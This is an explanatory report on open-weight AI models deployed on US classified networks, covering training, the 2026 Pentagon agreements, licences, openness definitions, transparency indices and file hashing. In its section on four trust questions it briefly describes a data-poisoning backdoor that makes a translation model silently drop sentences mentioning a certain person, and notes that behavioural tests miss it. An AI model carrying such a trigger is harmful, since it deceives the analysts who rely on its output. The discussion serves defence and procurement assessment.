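# Open-weight AI models on classified government networks: what a licence permits and what can be verified

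## Open-weight models and their arrival on classified networks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are numbers, set by a long computation called training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Since at least 2025, the US military and its contractors have been putting such models on classified networks. Officials, companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software, where it means that the author has published a program's source code under a licence to use, study, modify and share it. Publishing weights gives outsiders some of the same freedoms but much less that they can read, so it is harder for a government to find out whether it can trust an open-weight model than whether it can trust open-source software.

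### What a model consists of

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Most of the calculation consists of multiplying numbers by the model's weights and adding the results. Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion weights and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per weight, a file of the weights would take up about half a terabyte.

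The program that loads this file and does the arithmetic is called the inference code. It is ordinary software that a programmer can read, and it can often run many different models. The differences between models' answers come mostly from their weights.

Training begins with weights that are close to random. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text from the training data, has it predict each next token, and measures how wrong the predictions were. This measure is called the loss, L. For each weight w, calculus shows in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and the code moves the weight slightly that way:

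new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For Beam it peaked at about 0.00076 and fell to a thousandth of that by the end. Reflection used a refined version of the rule, which adjusts each step based on earlier ones. The company's figures for the opening phase of the run imply about 470,000 steps in all, each on about 50 million tokens. No one chooses the value of any single weight or could say after training what most of the weights are for.

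This first stage, pretraining, ran on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors for just under four weeks and processed 23.8 trillion tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks such as fixing software or searching the web, and training strengthened whatever led to the successful attempts. Beam made more than 100 million attempts over another four weeks, on about 10,500 processors.

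Reflection AI describes the pretraining data by category: 35% English web pages, 35% computer code, 24% science and mathematics, 5% web pages in other languages, and a small remainder. The company started with 245 billion web pages from outside suppliers and from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents, then sorted and filtered these with its own software. It found that a widely used set of filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the technical web text it kept. Another team starting from the same pages would have made different decisions, trained on different text, and ended up with different weights.

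The training record consists of the data, code, settings, intermediate versions and logs, and shows how the weights were produced. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the weights along with the training data, the training code and records of the run. The developer of an open-weight model may publish all, some or none of the training record.

### Source code, builds and weights

A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler then turns it into machine code, which the computer runs. This translation is called the build. An outsider who has the source code can read it to look for flaws or tricks, such as a line that lets in anyone who types a particular password. They can also repeat the build and check whether the result matches the program that the vendor distributes. This can reveal that the vendor, or an intruder at the vendor,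 is distributing something other than what the published source describes.

In this comparison, weights are like machine code. They are the output of training, and no line in them corresponds to a rule such as "refuse this request" or "translate this word this way".

| | Software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What people write or select | Source code | Training data, training code and settings |
| The build | Compiling, often minutes on one computer | Training, weeks on thousands of processors |
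| What the user receives | Machine code | Weights |
| How a user changes it | Edit the source and build again | Train the weights further |

The comparison fails in the last row. Machine code is awkward to alter on purpose, so programmers go back to the source. But anyone who has a model's weights can continue training them on new data, which is called fine-tuning, without seeing the original data. One military example is EdgeRunner 20B. Carahsoft, which sells technology to government, describes it as a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned on 1.6 million military records and able to run on air-gapped equipment. Businesses do the same. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), a main attraction of open weights is that an organisation can fine-tune a model on its own private data and run it on infrastructure it controls.

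There is a fair case for calling these models "open source", because the weights let users change a model in much of the way that source code lets them change a program. But weights are far less useful than source code for finding out what is in the model. A user can fine-tune a model well without knowing anything about its earlier training, because fine-tuning adds further training on top of the existing weights.

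Even with Beam's complete data and code, a user would need thousands of the most expensive processors for weeks to repeat the training run, and few agencies would do that to check up on a supplier. If a developer publishes its training data, most users will probably benefit from searching the data rather than from training the model again.

Weights are not completely opaque, either. Whoever holds them can carry out internal inspection, which means studying the weights and the model's internal activity while it runs. This isn't possible for someone who can only send questions to a vendor's server. How much can be learned from internal inspection is a scientific question that does not depend on the licence.

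### Why classified networks favour a local model

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to any less secure network. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the War Department, grades its computing environments by Impact Level. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Impact Level 6 covers networks handling secret data and that Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

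Most people use AI models by exchanging text with the developer's servers over the internet, which an air gap prevents. Staff can instead carry an open-weight model's file across the gap, install it with its inference code on the agency's own machines, and run it without contacting the developer again. Local operation also appeals to forces in the field. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), a speaker named Tadross pointed out that a unit facing an enemy with advanced electronic warfare could not count on radio contact with the mainland or even its own forward post.

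Closed models can also run on air-gapped networks, because a vendor can install one inside a secure government cloud and keep the weights to itself. Anthropic's Claude ran on classified networks this way, as part of Palantir's Maven system, before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were in use on Maven by September 2026. Open-weight models differ from closed ones in who holds the weights file and who may alter it.

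### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use". Officials promised an architecture that would prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much money was involved.

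Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the choice of companies on CNBC the same day. He said the department wanted to work with more than one supplier, including cloud companies and developers of both proprietary and open-source models, and described the open-source part as "a new effort". American weapons and equipment had already included open-source software for years, and contractors had already used open-weight models in military work. The new element seems to have been an agreement between the department itself and companies whose offer is based on publishing their models' weights.

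Two of the eight, NVIDIA and Reflection, fit that description best. The chipmaker NVIDIA develops a family of open models called Nemotron, and TechSpot reported that its agreement centres on them. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which NVIDIA backs. Reflection had not released any model by May. Officials may have seen unpublished work, but outside researchers could not have examined a Reflection model by then. Any confidence the Pentagon had in the company therefore cannot have come from public scrutiny, the usual reason given for preferring open models.

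Reflection has since released an open-weight model, Beam. When the company presented it on 5 October 2026, its chief executive said that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). The weights followed on 16 October, five and a half months after the Pentagon's announcement, in several versions, some of which store each number less precisely to save memory. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also supplied code templates for fine-tuning, tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safeguards, and ready-made settings for popular inference software. The article's headline calls this open-sourcing, but Reflection's technical report uses the more exact term "open-weight".

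Part of the official interest in American open models comes from competition with China, whose companies have given away strong models for years. Reflection released Beam one day after Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, by the two companies' own published scores, both models trailed the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step computer tasks. An agency that uses only American open-weight models may therefore give up some performance, at least on work of that kind.

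### Two deployments

Lilt, a translation company in San Francisco, analyses foreign intelligence for the US military. Its software must run on government servers without an internet connection, so it developed its own models or used open-weight ones, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, according to a WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*. OpenAI's models were not an option while customers could reach them only online, but that changed when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which run locally.

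Lilt's military work has grown since. In February 2026 the company announced that two Pentagon offices, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Defense Innovation Unit, were deploying its platform worldwide across the Army, Navy and Air Force (PR Newswire, 2026). Its website describes a contract that gives hundreds of service members access "across multiple classification levels". Much of the translation that the software is meant to speed up had been done by what personnel called "fingers and eyeballs". Trust matters even in this plain task because an analyst who needs a machine translation often can't read the original, and so may be unable to tell that a sentence is missing.

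The second deployment changes the model more than the first does. On 29 June 2026 Palantir, whose software many US agencies use to combine and analyse their data, announced an "intelligent engine" for running Nemotron models in classified and other sensitive settings. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the engine collects data on how people use the model and on the steps the model takes, then uses that data to train it further. Palantir also promises strict separation between customers, explicit authorisation for each use of data and full auditability. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* adds that agencies can run the customised models on their own air-gapped infrastructure and keep full ownership of them, including "the weights that encode their operational knowledge".

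These are the sellers' descriptions of their own product. If the engine works as they describe, the model an agency runs after a year will no longer be the one NVIDIA published. Outside researchers may have tested the published version thoroughly, but they will never see the agency's version, which only people with the right clearance can test.

### The case for open weights

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, that "Safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". TechSpot quoted him in its account of the May agreements. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July 2026 and signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, makes the security argument more fully. Seven of the eight companies in the May agreements signed it, if Amazon counts for its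 cloud division; Oracle did not. Many signatories sell open models or services around them, but others, such as OpenAI and Google, earn much of their AI income from closed models, so simple self-interest doesn't explain the whole list.

The signatories argue that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models. They say closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. NVIDIA makes the same case to government customers under the heading "trust through transparency".

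How much of this carries over from software depends on what "inspect" means. A user can read a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. Beam's has 52 layers, most of them with 256 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses eight for any one token. An engineer can use this information to run the model efficiently, but not to tell whether it would mistranslate a certain name. When the signatories give details, they mostly speak of examining how models behave, which outsiders can also do with a closed model if the vendor lets them. Holding the weights makes such testing cheaper, private and unlimited, and also allows internal inspection. That is a real advantage, and more testers will find more of the ordinary faults, but it is a smaller advantage than being able to read source code.

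The advocates' argument about control is stronger. The retired major general James Marks (2026), in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, argues that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network, and that the provider of a closed model can rewrite its policies or restrict access overnight. An agency with the weights on its own machines doesn't face that risk, but the developer can't step in to repair the model either. The July letter concedes that open weights in general are "beyond the original developer's control" once released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

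The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set out the argument about dependence on one vendor in 2024, before any of the deployments and while legislators were considering limits on the release of open models. Its *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares weights to the technical data the military needs to maintain its hardware. When the Army chose a new assault aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open design. The winner gave full access to the data needed for maintenance. In the same way, a department that holds a model's weights can let several contractors compete to retune it. CSIS also pointed to the use of open-source software such as Linux on warships and missile-warning satellites. It expected benefits for supplier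 diversity, security and specialised uses, but called its evidence preliminary.

The comparison works well as an argument about maintenance but less well as one about trust, because an engineer can read a part's material and dimensions off a drawing, while nobody can read a model's training data off its weights. CSIS saw it as a further advantage that an agency running an open model locally might not need to certify the developer at all. Skipping certification would save time, but it would also remove one of the few occasions when someone with authority asks the developer how it trained the model.

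The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthened the argument about dependence. The company wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Vincent quotes him as explaining that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several suppliers solves that problem, even if some of them provide closed models. Open weights alone do not, because a downloaded model doesn't improve unless someone trains it further.

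### Four questions behind the word "trustworthy"

Advocates and critics of open weights often talk past each other because "trustworthy" covers several things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. It helps to split the word into four questions:

1. Is the file the one released? Somebody may have altered or replaced it between the developer's computer and the classified server. Answering this takes a comparison of files, and no knowledge of what the model does.
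2. Does it do the task? A behavioural test, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs, can answer this for the kinds of input that the testers thought to include.
3. What was it trained on? The answer is in the training record. Without the record, a user has the developer's description and whatever researchers can infer from the model.
4. Does it hide behaviour? The main worry is a backdoor, behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A behavioural test will miss it unless the testers happen to include the trigger. Internal inspection might find it without the trigger.

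A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose an agency installs a model to translate intercepted messages. The file matches the developer's original exactly, and the translations score well against those of human linguists. Both checks would still pass if someone had added a few thousand doctored examples to the training data to make the model drop a sentence whenever a certain person's name appears.

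An agency that trains a model further on the network, using a service like the one Palantir offers, creates a new weights file with no published version to compare it against. It has to test the model on its task again and keep a record of the training it did. It knows only what the developer chose to publish about the earlier training.

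## What licences permit and what developers disclose

An open-weight model's licence sets out what others may do with the model. Common licences do not require the developer to disclose what data it trained the model on, how it ran the training or what its tests found. An agency can therefore have all the legal rights it needs to run and alter a model while knowing very little about how the model came to behave as it does.

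### MIT and Apache 2.0

Copyright law bars people from copying or changing someone else's work without the owner's consent. A licence gives that consent, usually with conditions. Many developers of open-weight models use licences written for software long before such models existed.

The MIT License is the shortest of these licences. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under it in January 2025. Anyone with a copy may use, change, publish and sell it, provided that further copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The licence does not restrict the purpose of use, so military users have the same rights as anyone else. The author provides the work "as is", without warranty, and accepts no liability for damage.

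OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Contributors license any of their patents that the work needs, and a user who files a patent suit over the work loses that patent licence. Anyone who passes on an altered version must mark the files they changed. Like MIT, Apache 2.0 does not restrict military use, so EdgeRunner needed no special permission under it to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on military records. Its warranty disclaimer resembles MIT's but adds that users alone must judge whether the work suits their purpose.

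Neither licence requires anyone to publish source code. Apache 2.0 defines a "source" form, which is the one people prefer for making modifications, and an "object" form, such as a compiled program, and it lets people distribute a work in either. A company could therefore release a compiled program under Apache 2.0 and keep the source code private. People expect source code with an Apache licence because programmers nearly always apply the licence to source code.

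These licences also fit AI models imperfectly. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) argued on behalf of the Linux Foundation that the older licences might not clearly grant rights in data and weights, and that they generally do not address whether their conditions affect a model's output. Dolan was proposing a newer licence, which NVIDIA now uses, to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences.

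### Meta's Llama licence and its military clause

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets users copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, on several conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama to improve another model and then distributes it must give that model a name beginning with "Llama". Meta can end the licence of a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model.

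The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, so breaking the policy breaches the licence. The policy forbids activities that risk death or injury, including any use related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also bans creating malware and removing the model's safety measures. Read literally, the policy rules out most of what a defence or intelligence agency would want a model for.

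Yet Lilt and other contractors have built military tools on Llama. Meta allows this under a separate exception it granted in November 2024 to US defence agencies and their contractors. NDTV reported that more than a dozen agencies and companies would get access, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer to allied countries in Europe and Asia, to NATO and to European Union institutions. Meta released Llama 4 five months after granting the exception and kept the ban in that model's public policy.

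The military's right to use Llama therefore comes from Meta's consent rather than from the public licence, so an agency that uses open weights can still depend legally on its supplier. Meta cannot switch off a copy on an air-gapped server, but it may be able to withdraw its consent, depending on what it agreed with each recipient. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences carry no such risk because they never excluded the military.

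Meta also provides Llama "as is", and users assume all risks. The policy's one duty to warn falls on those who build on Llama, who must tell their end users about "any known dangers of your AI system". Neither document requires Meta to tell builders about dangers in the model.

### NVIDIA's licences

NVIDIA's licences matter most for the classified networks, given Nemotron's role there. The company uses several, two of them from 2026. In its Open Model Agreement, NVIDIA (2026) grants a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute its models, including commercially. Users must pass on the licence text, keep the notices, and obey export controls and sanctions. If they sue anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright, they lose their rights to that model. The agreement contains no limit on military use.

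In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would put future Nemotron models under OpenMDW-1.1, the licence that Dolan later submitted to the OSI. NVIDIA released one such model, *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), in August. OpenMDW-1.1 covers a model and everything the developer supplies with it, such as data, documents and software. Users may do as they like with all of it if they keep the licence and notices in any copies they pass on. The licence doesn't restrict outputs. Here too, a lawsuit over patents or copyright ends the user's rights.

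Under OpenMDW's unusually explicit disclaimer, the provider does not warrant "the absence of latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable". A backdoor would be a latent defect. The user is solely responsible for "performing any due diligence" on the model and anything incorporated in it. Companies that give products away almost always refuse to guarantee them, so these terms do not suggest that NVIDIA has something to hide. NVIDIA's own agreement disclaims warranties unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing, so an agency that pays for support could negotiate for them.

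A licence can obscure who made a model. On its *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, NVIDIA offers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai for download under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, with the MIT License listed as additional information. A buyer who checked only the main licence might think the model is American. NVIDIA did not train it and could describe its training data only as far as Z.ai had shared them.

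### Why a permission to modify is not a duty to inform

In a licence of this kind, the owner promises not to sue people who copy or change the work, and the conditions apply to those who receive it. NVIDIA's agreement defines the licensed work as the model, software, weights and documents "made available under the License". OpenMDW-1.1 likewise covers the materials "provided to you". Training data that the developer keeps on its own servers are not part of the licensed work, so the permission to modify that work does not cover them.

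Some software licences, such as the GNU General Public License that covers the core of Linux, require anyone who receives a program and passes it on in compiled form to offer its source code too. The original owner needs no licence to distribute its own work, so it breaches nothing by leaving part of it out. A stricter licence for AI models would therefore bind companies that modify a model and resell it, but the company that trained the model could still disclose nothing.

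This gap in the licence rarely matters for software, because programmers normally release source code under an open-source licence, and publishing that code is itself the disclosure. Model developers instead license the weights, which are closer to the output of a build, so the same licence terms come with much less information.

### The dispute over "open-source AI"

The OSI's Open Source Definition dates from 1998 and has ten criteria. One requires the program to include source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, which excludes compiled or deliberately obscured code. Two others forbid discrimination against any group of people or any field of activity. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences meet both, but Llama's licence doesn't because of its military clause and its rule for very large companies.

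The OSI approves licences, however, and does not inspect what developers release under them. When Dolan affirmed that OpenMDW-1.1 complies with the definition, he singled out four criteria: the rights to modify and redistribute, the two bans on discrimination, and a rule about other software in the same package. He did not single out the source code requirement, which is unsurprising in an application about a licence. But the omission shows how a model can carry an approved licence while its developer publishes nothing resembling source code.

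People disagreed about what counts as a model's source code. The weights might qualify if source code is the form people prefer to modify, but anyone who wants to study how the model was made, or to build it differently, needs the data and the training code.

In October 2024 the OSI answered with a separate Open Source AI Definition. To meet it, a developer must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. The developer must also supply "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That includes where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must list all the data that are publicly available or for sale and say where to get them, but does not have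 to release data that it cannot share.

While the OSI was drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. By the same standard, neither gpt-oss nor DeepSeek-R1 is open-source AI, although both use licences that the OSI approved long ago.

Many advocates of free software thought the rule too weak. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, objected that it eroded the meaning of "open source". Researchers behind the European Open Source AI Index have argued that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. A user with only a description of the data cannot repeat the training or check that the description is accurate, so the freedom to study the system, which the definition includes, depends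 on trusting the developer. Meta, by contrast, rejected the idea that one definition could cover all AI.

The OSI replied that some data cannot lawfully be published. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to post them online. Some countries let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. A definition that required publishing every training document would shut out medical models and favour developers who can rely on data that are free to share. According to Meta, Llama 4's training data, for example, include people's interactions with its chatbot, Meta AI, and publishing those would expose private conversations.

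This is a good reason not to require developers to publish all their data before they can call a model "open source". It is less help to an agency that wants to know whether a model has hidden behaviour. Reflection's breakdown of Beam's data by category would look the same if someone had slipped in a few thousand doctored pages, and the agency would need the documents themselves to find those pages. A law that bars a developer from publishing data may still let a customer examine the data in confidence, and an agency could ask for this in a contract.

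Some developers have avoided the legal problem by choosing their data differently. Apertus, a model that the Swiss AI Initiative released in 2025, was trained only on openly available data. Its developers left out material from websites that had opted out of automated collection, including sites that opted out after others had already collected their data. This took extra work and excluded text that competitors use, but outsiders can rebuild the training set.

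### Openwashing

Critics call it "openwashing" when a company advertises a product as open source but withholds most of what the phrase leads people to expect. Dingemanse (2025), one of the founders of the European index, gives the example of Lumo, an AI assistant from the privacy company Proton. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source, "so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". Elsewhere it said Lumo was based on open-source language models but didn't name them. An app's published code might let someone check where the app sends a user's messages, but it doesn't show how an unnamed model was trained.

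Much of the loose use of "open source" is probably habit rather than deceit. Meta's announcement to allied governments calls Llama "an open source platform", and NDTV's article also calls it open source, in the same sentence that quotes the ban on military use. The confusion persists even when the licence is open source. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called it "open source" in its headline. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group OpenUK, who welcomed "a true open source licence" but noted that the model was not fully open source because Meta had released only the weights and not the training data or code.

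Calling an open-weight model "open source" can mislead a government, because the term suggests that outsiders have already inspected the model and would have reported any problems. Outsiders may have run thousands of tests on it, but nobody outside the company has read the material used to train it.

### What surveys of disclosure have found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their leading models. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven sent reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently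 and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then contest the results or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop may look worse than it is, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, reworked another 36 and made several stricter. But some of it reflects companies publishing less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

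In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that release weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but their scores fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Writer, which does not release the weights of its leading model, scored 72, so a buyer would have learned more about how that model was made than about how DeepSeek's was.

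Training data were the weakest area. Five indicators cover the size of the data, the mix of languages, the mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access, and whether outsiders could reproduce the data. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of these points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned one each, for stating the size. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. This differs from the reason the OSI gave, because a company may be free to say what it used but prefer not to give evidence to people who might sue it. IBM faces the same courts and earned all 34 points for disclosing its resources, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

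The total scores include points for matters such as water use and whistleblower protection, which do not help an agency judge a weights file. On the 34 indicators about resources, which bear most directly on what a model was trained on, the average was about 9. A company can also earn a point with a brief answer. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, two sentences earn Meta the point for disclosing how it acquired its data, and they name only broad sources, such as publicly available data, licensed data and posts on Instagram and Facebook. The scorers did not check such answers against the data.

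The index also leaves out some of the suppliers that matter most here. NVIDIA and Microsoft declined to take part, and Reflection had no model to score. OpenAI's entry covers its closed model o3, not gpt-oss. The index also excludes universities and non-profits, which have published some of the most complete training records.

The European Open Source AI Index fills part of that gap because it grades individual models, whoever made them. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) developed it from a comparison of chatbots they started in 2023. Its database, described on Ecosyste.ms, covers 14 aspects of openness in three groups. Five concern what people can download: the training code, and the data and weights for both the base model and the finished one. Six concern documentation, such as scientific papers and a "datasheet" that describes a data set in a standard form. Three concern access, including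 the licence. Contributors are asked to link each judgement to evidence.

The licence is one of 14 aspects that the European Open Source AI Index assesses. To meet the test, OSI-approved licences must cover the whole project, "including all data sources and training pipeline code". An Apache licence on the weights alone would not meet this test. Llama 4 does badly on several aspects, with no scientific paper, preprint or datasheet in its entry and a licence that the OSI does not recognise. The index's list of models, last updated on 27 August 2026, opens with YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ, OLMo and SmolLM. Of these, only SmolLM is developed by a company, Hugging Face. The others come from a university school, a non-profit institute and two research collaborations.

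The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores availability and transparency separately. Its *Openness Index Methodology* awards a model up to three points for downloadable weights and up to three for a licence without meaningful limits. Disclosure earns transparency points, so a generous licence cannot make up for undisclosed training data and methods. Artificial Analysis (2025) scored NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 at 67 out of 100, citing its detailed technical reports, open tools and published data sets.

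### Similar licences, different disclosure

NVIDIA argues on its open-source page that being able to download a model means little if you can't reproduce it, and calls such a model "just a licensed black box". Four well-known open-weight models all have licences that allow almost any use, but their developers differ widely in how reproducible they make them.

| Model | Licence | Training data | Training code | Intermediate versions | Test results |
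|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Short general description | Not published | None | Published, including safety tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Size and general description | Not published | Base model and one experimental sibling, none from within pretraining | Capability scores published, without the code and prompts to repeat them |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | OpenMDW-1.1 | Large parts published | Recipes and tools published | Base versions of some models | Published, with tools to repeat them |
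| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Apache 2.0 | Published | Published | Published, from many points in the run | Published, with tools to repeat them |

The models in the first and last rows have the same licence, but their developers disclose very different amounts about how they were trained. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, and explains that OpenAI filtered out some dangerous biological and chemical material. It doesn't name the sources of the data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has published the text it trained Olmo 3 on, the code that processed it and copies of the model from successive stages of training.

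DeepSeek-R1 has the most permissive licence of the four models and one of the least complete disclosure records. DeepSeek published an account of its training method that has taught other teams a great deal, and it gave more detail about its computing hardware than most companies. But it scored only two of 12 points on the index for explaining how it acquired its data.

The Nemotron row needs some caution because it rests largely on NVIDIA's own account. The company ticks all four boxes for Nemotron 3 (weights, data, recipe and evaluations). But in its technical overview, it promises to release only the data it has the right to redistribute, so the tick for data doesn't mean that users get everything the model was trained on. The remainder might be harmless licensed text, but nobody outside the company can search it. Nemotron is still far more open than gpt-oss or R1, which is a practical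 advantage for an agency that has to choose among models already on classified networks.

Olmo 3 and Apertus are fully open models, so outsiders can investigate questions about them that they can't with the others. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match Olmo 3's answers. If the model repeats a strange claim about a foreign official, an analyst can look for the documents it might have come from. Copies of a model saved during training let researchers see roughly when a behaviour appeared and which data the model was processing at the time.

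The main drawback is capability. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and the largest Apertus has 70 billion, compared with 501.3 billion for Beam. Size doesn't fully determine capability, and either model could be good enough for a task such as sorting documents. An agency that wants the best available model for writing software would probably have to accept a less complete record. This trade-off exists because of who pays for large training runs; developers of large models could publish their data too.

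### How much openness a conclusion needs

Some questions about a model can be answered without the training record. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out the kinds of access that different scientific conclusions require. The paper is an argument about research methods rather than a survey, but an agency that tests a model faces the same difficulties as a scientist who studies one.

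A closed model that people reach only through a vendor's website or server presents three problems. First, the vendor may change the model, so earlier results no longer apply. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between March and June 2023. Second, the vendor may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so users can't tell what the model itself contributed. Third, users see only the final text. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis would want to know how probable the model rated the alternatives, and most closed systems don't reveal that.

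Downloading the weights largely solves all three. The file stays the same until someone changes it, and the user can run it without any additions and see every probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for measuring how a model behaves and comparing it with others, which supports part of what advocates of open weights claim. An agency can test how well an open-weight model translates Farsi at least as reliably as it could test a closed one, without any help from the developer. A vendor of closed models could narrow the gap by guaranteeing access to fixed versions, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did so with adequate assurances.

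Open weights are only sometimes enough to explain why a model behaves as it does. To trace a behaviour back to the training data, researchers often need the data, copies of the model saved during training, or both. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using models released with as much of this material as possible, and name OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM as the most open available.

Undisclosed training data can also make test scores hard to interpret. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score is then weak evidence of how it will handle new material. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An agency could search Olmo 3's training data for the questions, but to test gpt-oss or DeepSeek-R1 it would have to write its own questions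 that have never been online.

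## What the published files themselves can prove

Besides the weights, an open-weight release usually contains a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer that turns text into tokens, a chat template that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects, and sometimes program code. Before anyone runs the model, a security officer can check whether the files are the ones the developer released and whether loading them could run malicious code. The officer can also compare the model's structure and ancestry with the developer's description, but can learn far less about the training data from the files.

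### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a half-terabyte file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the copy on a classified server matches the hash the developer computed, the two files are identical for all practical purposes.

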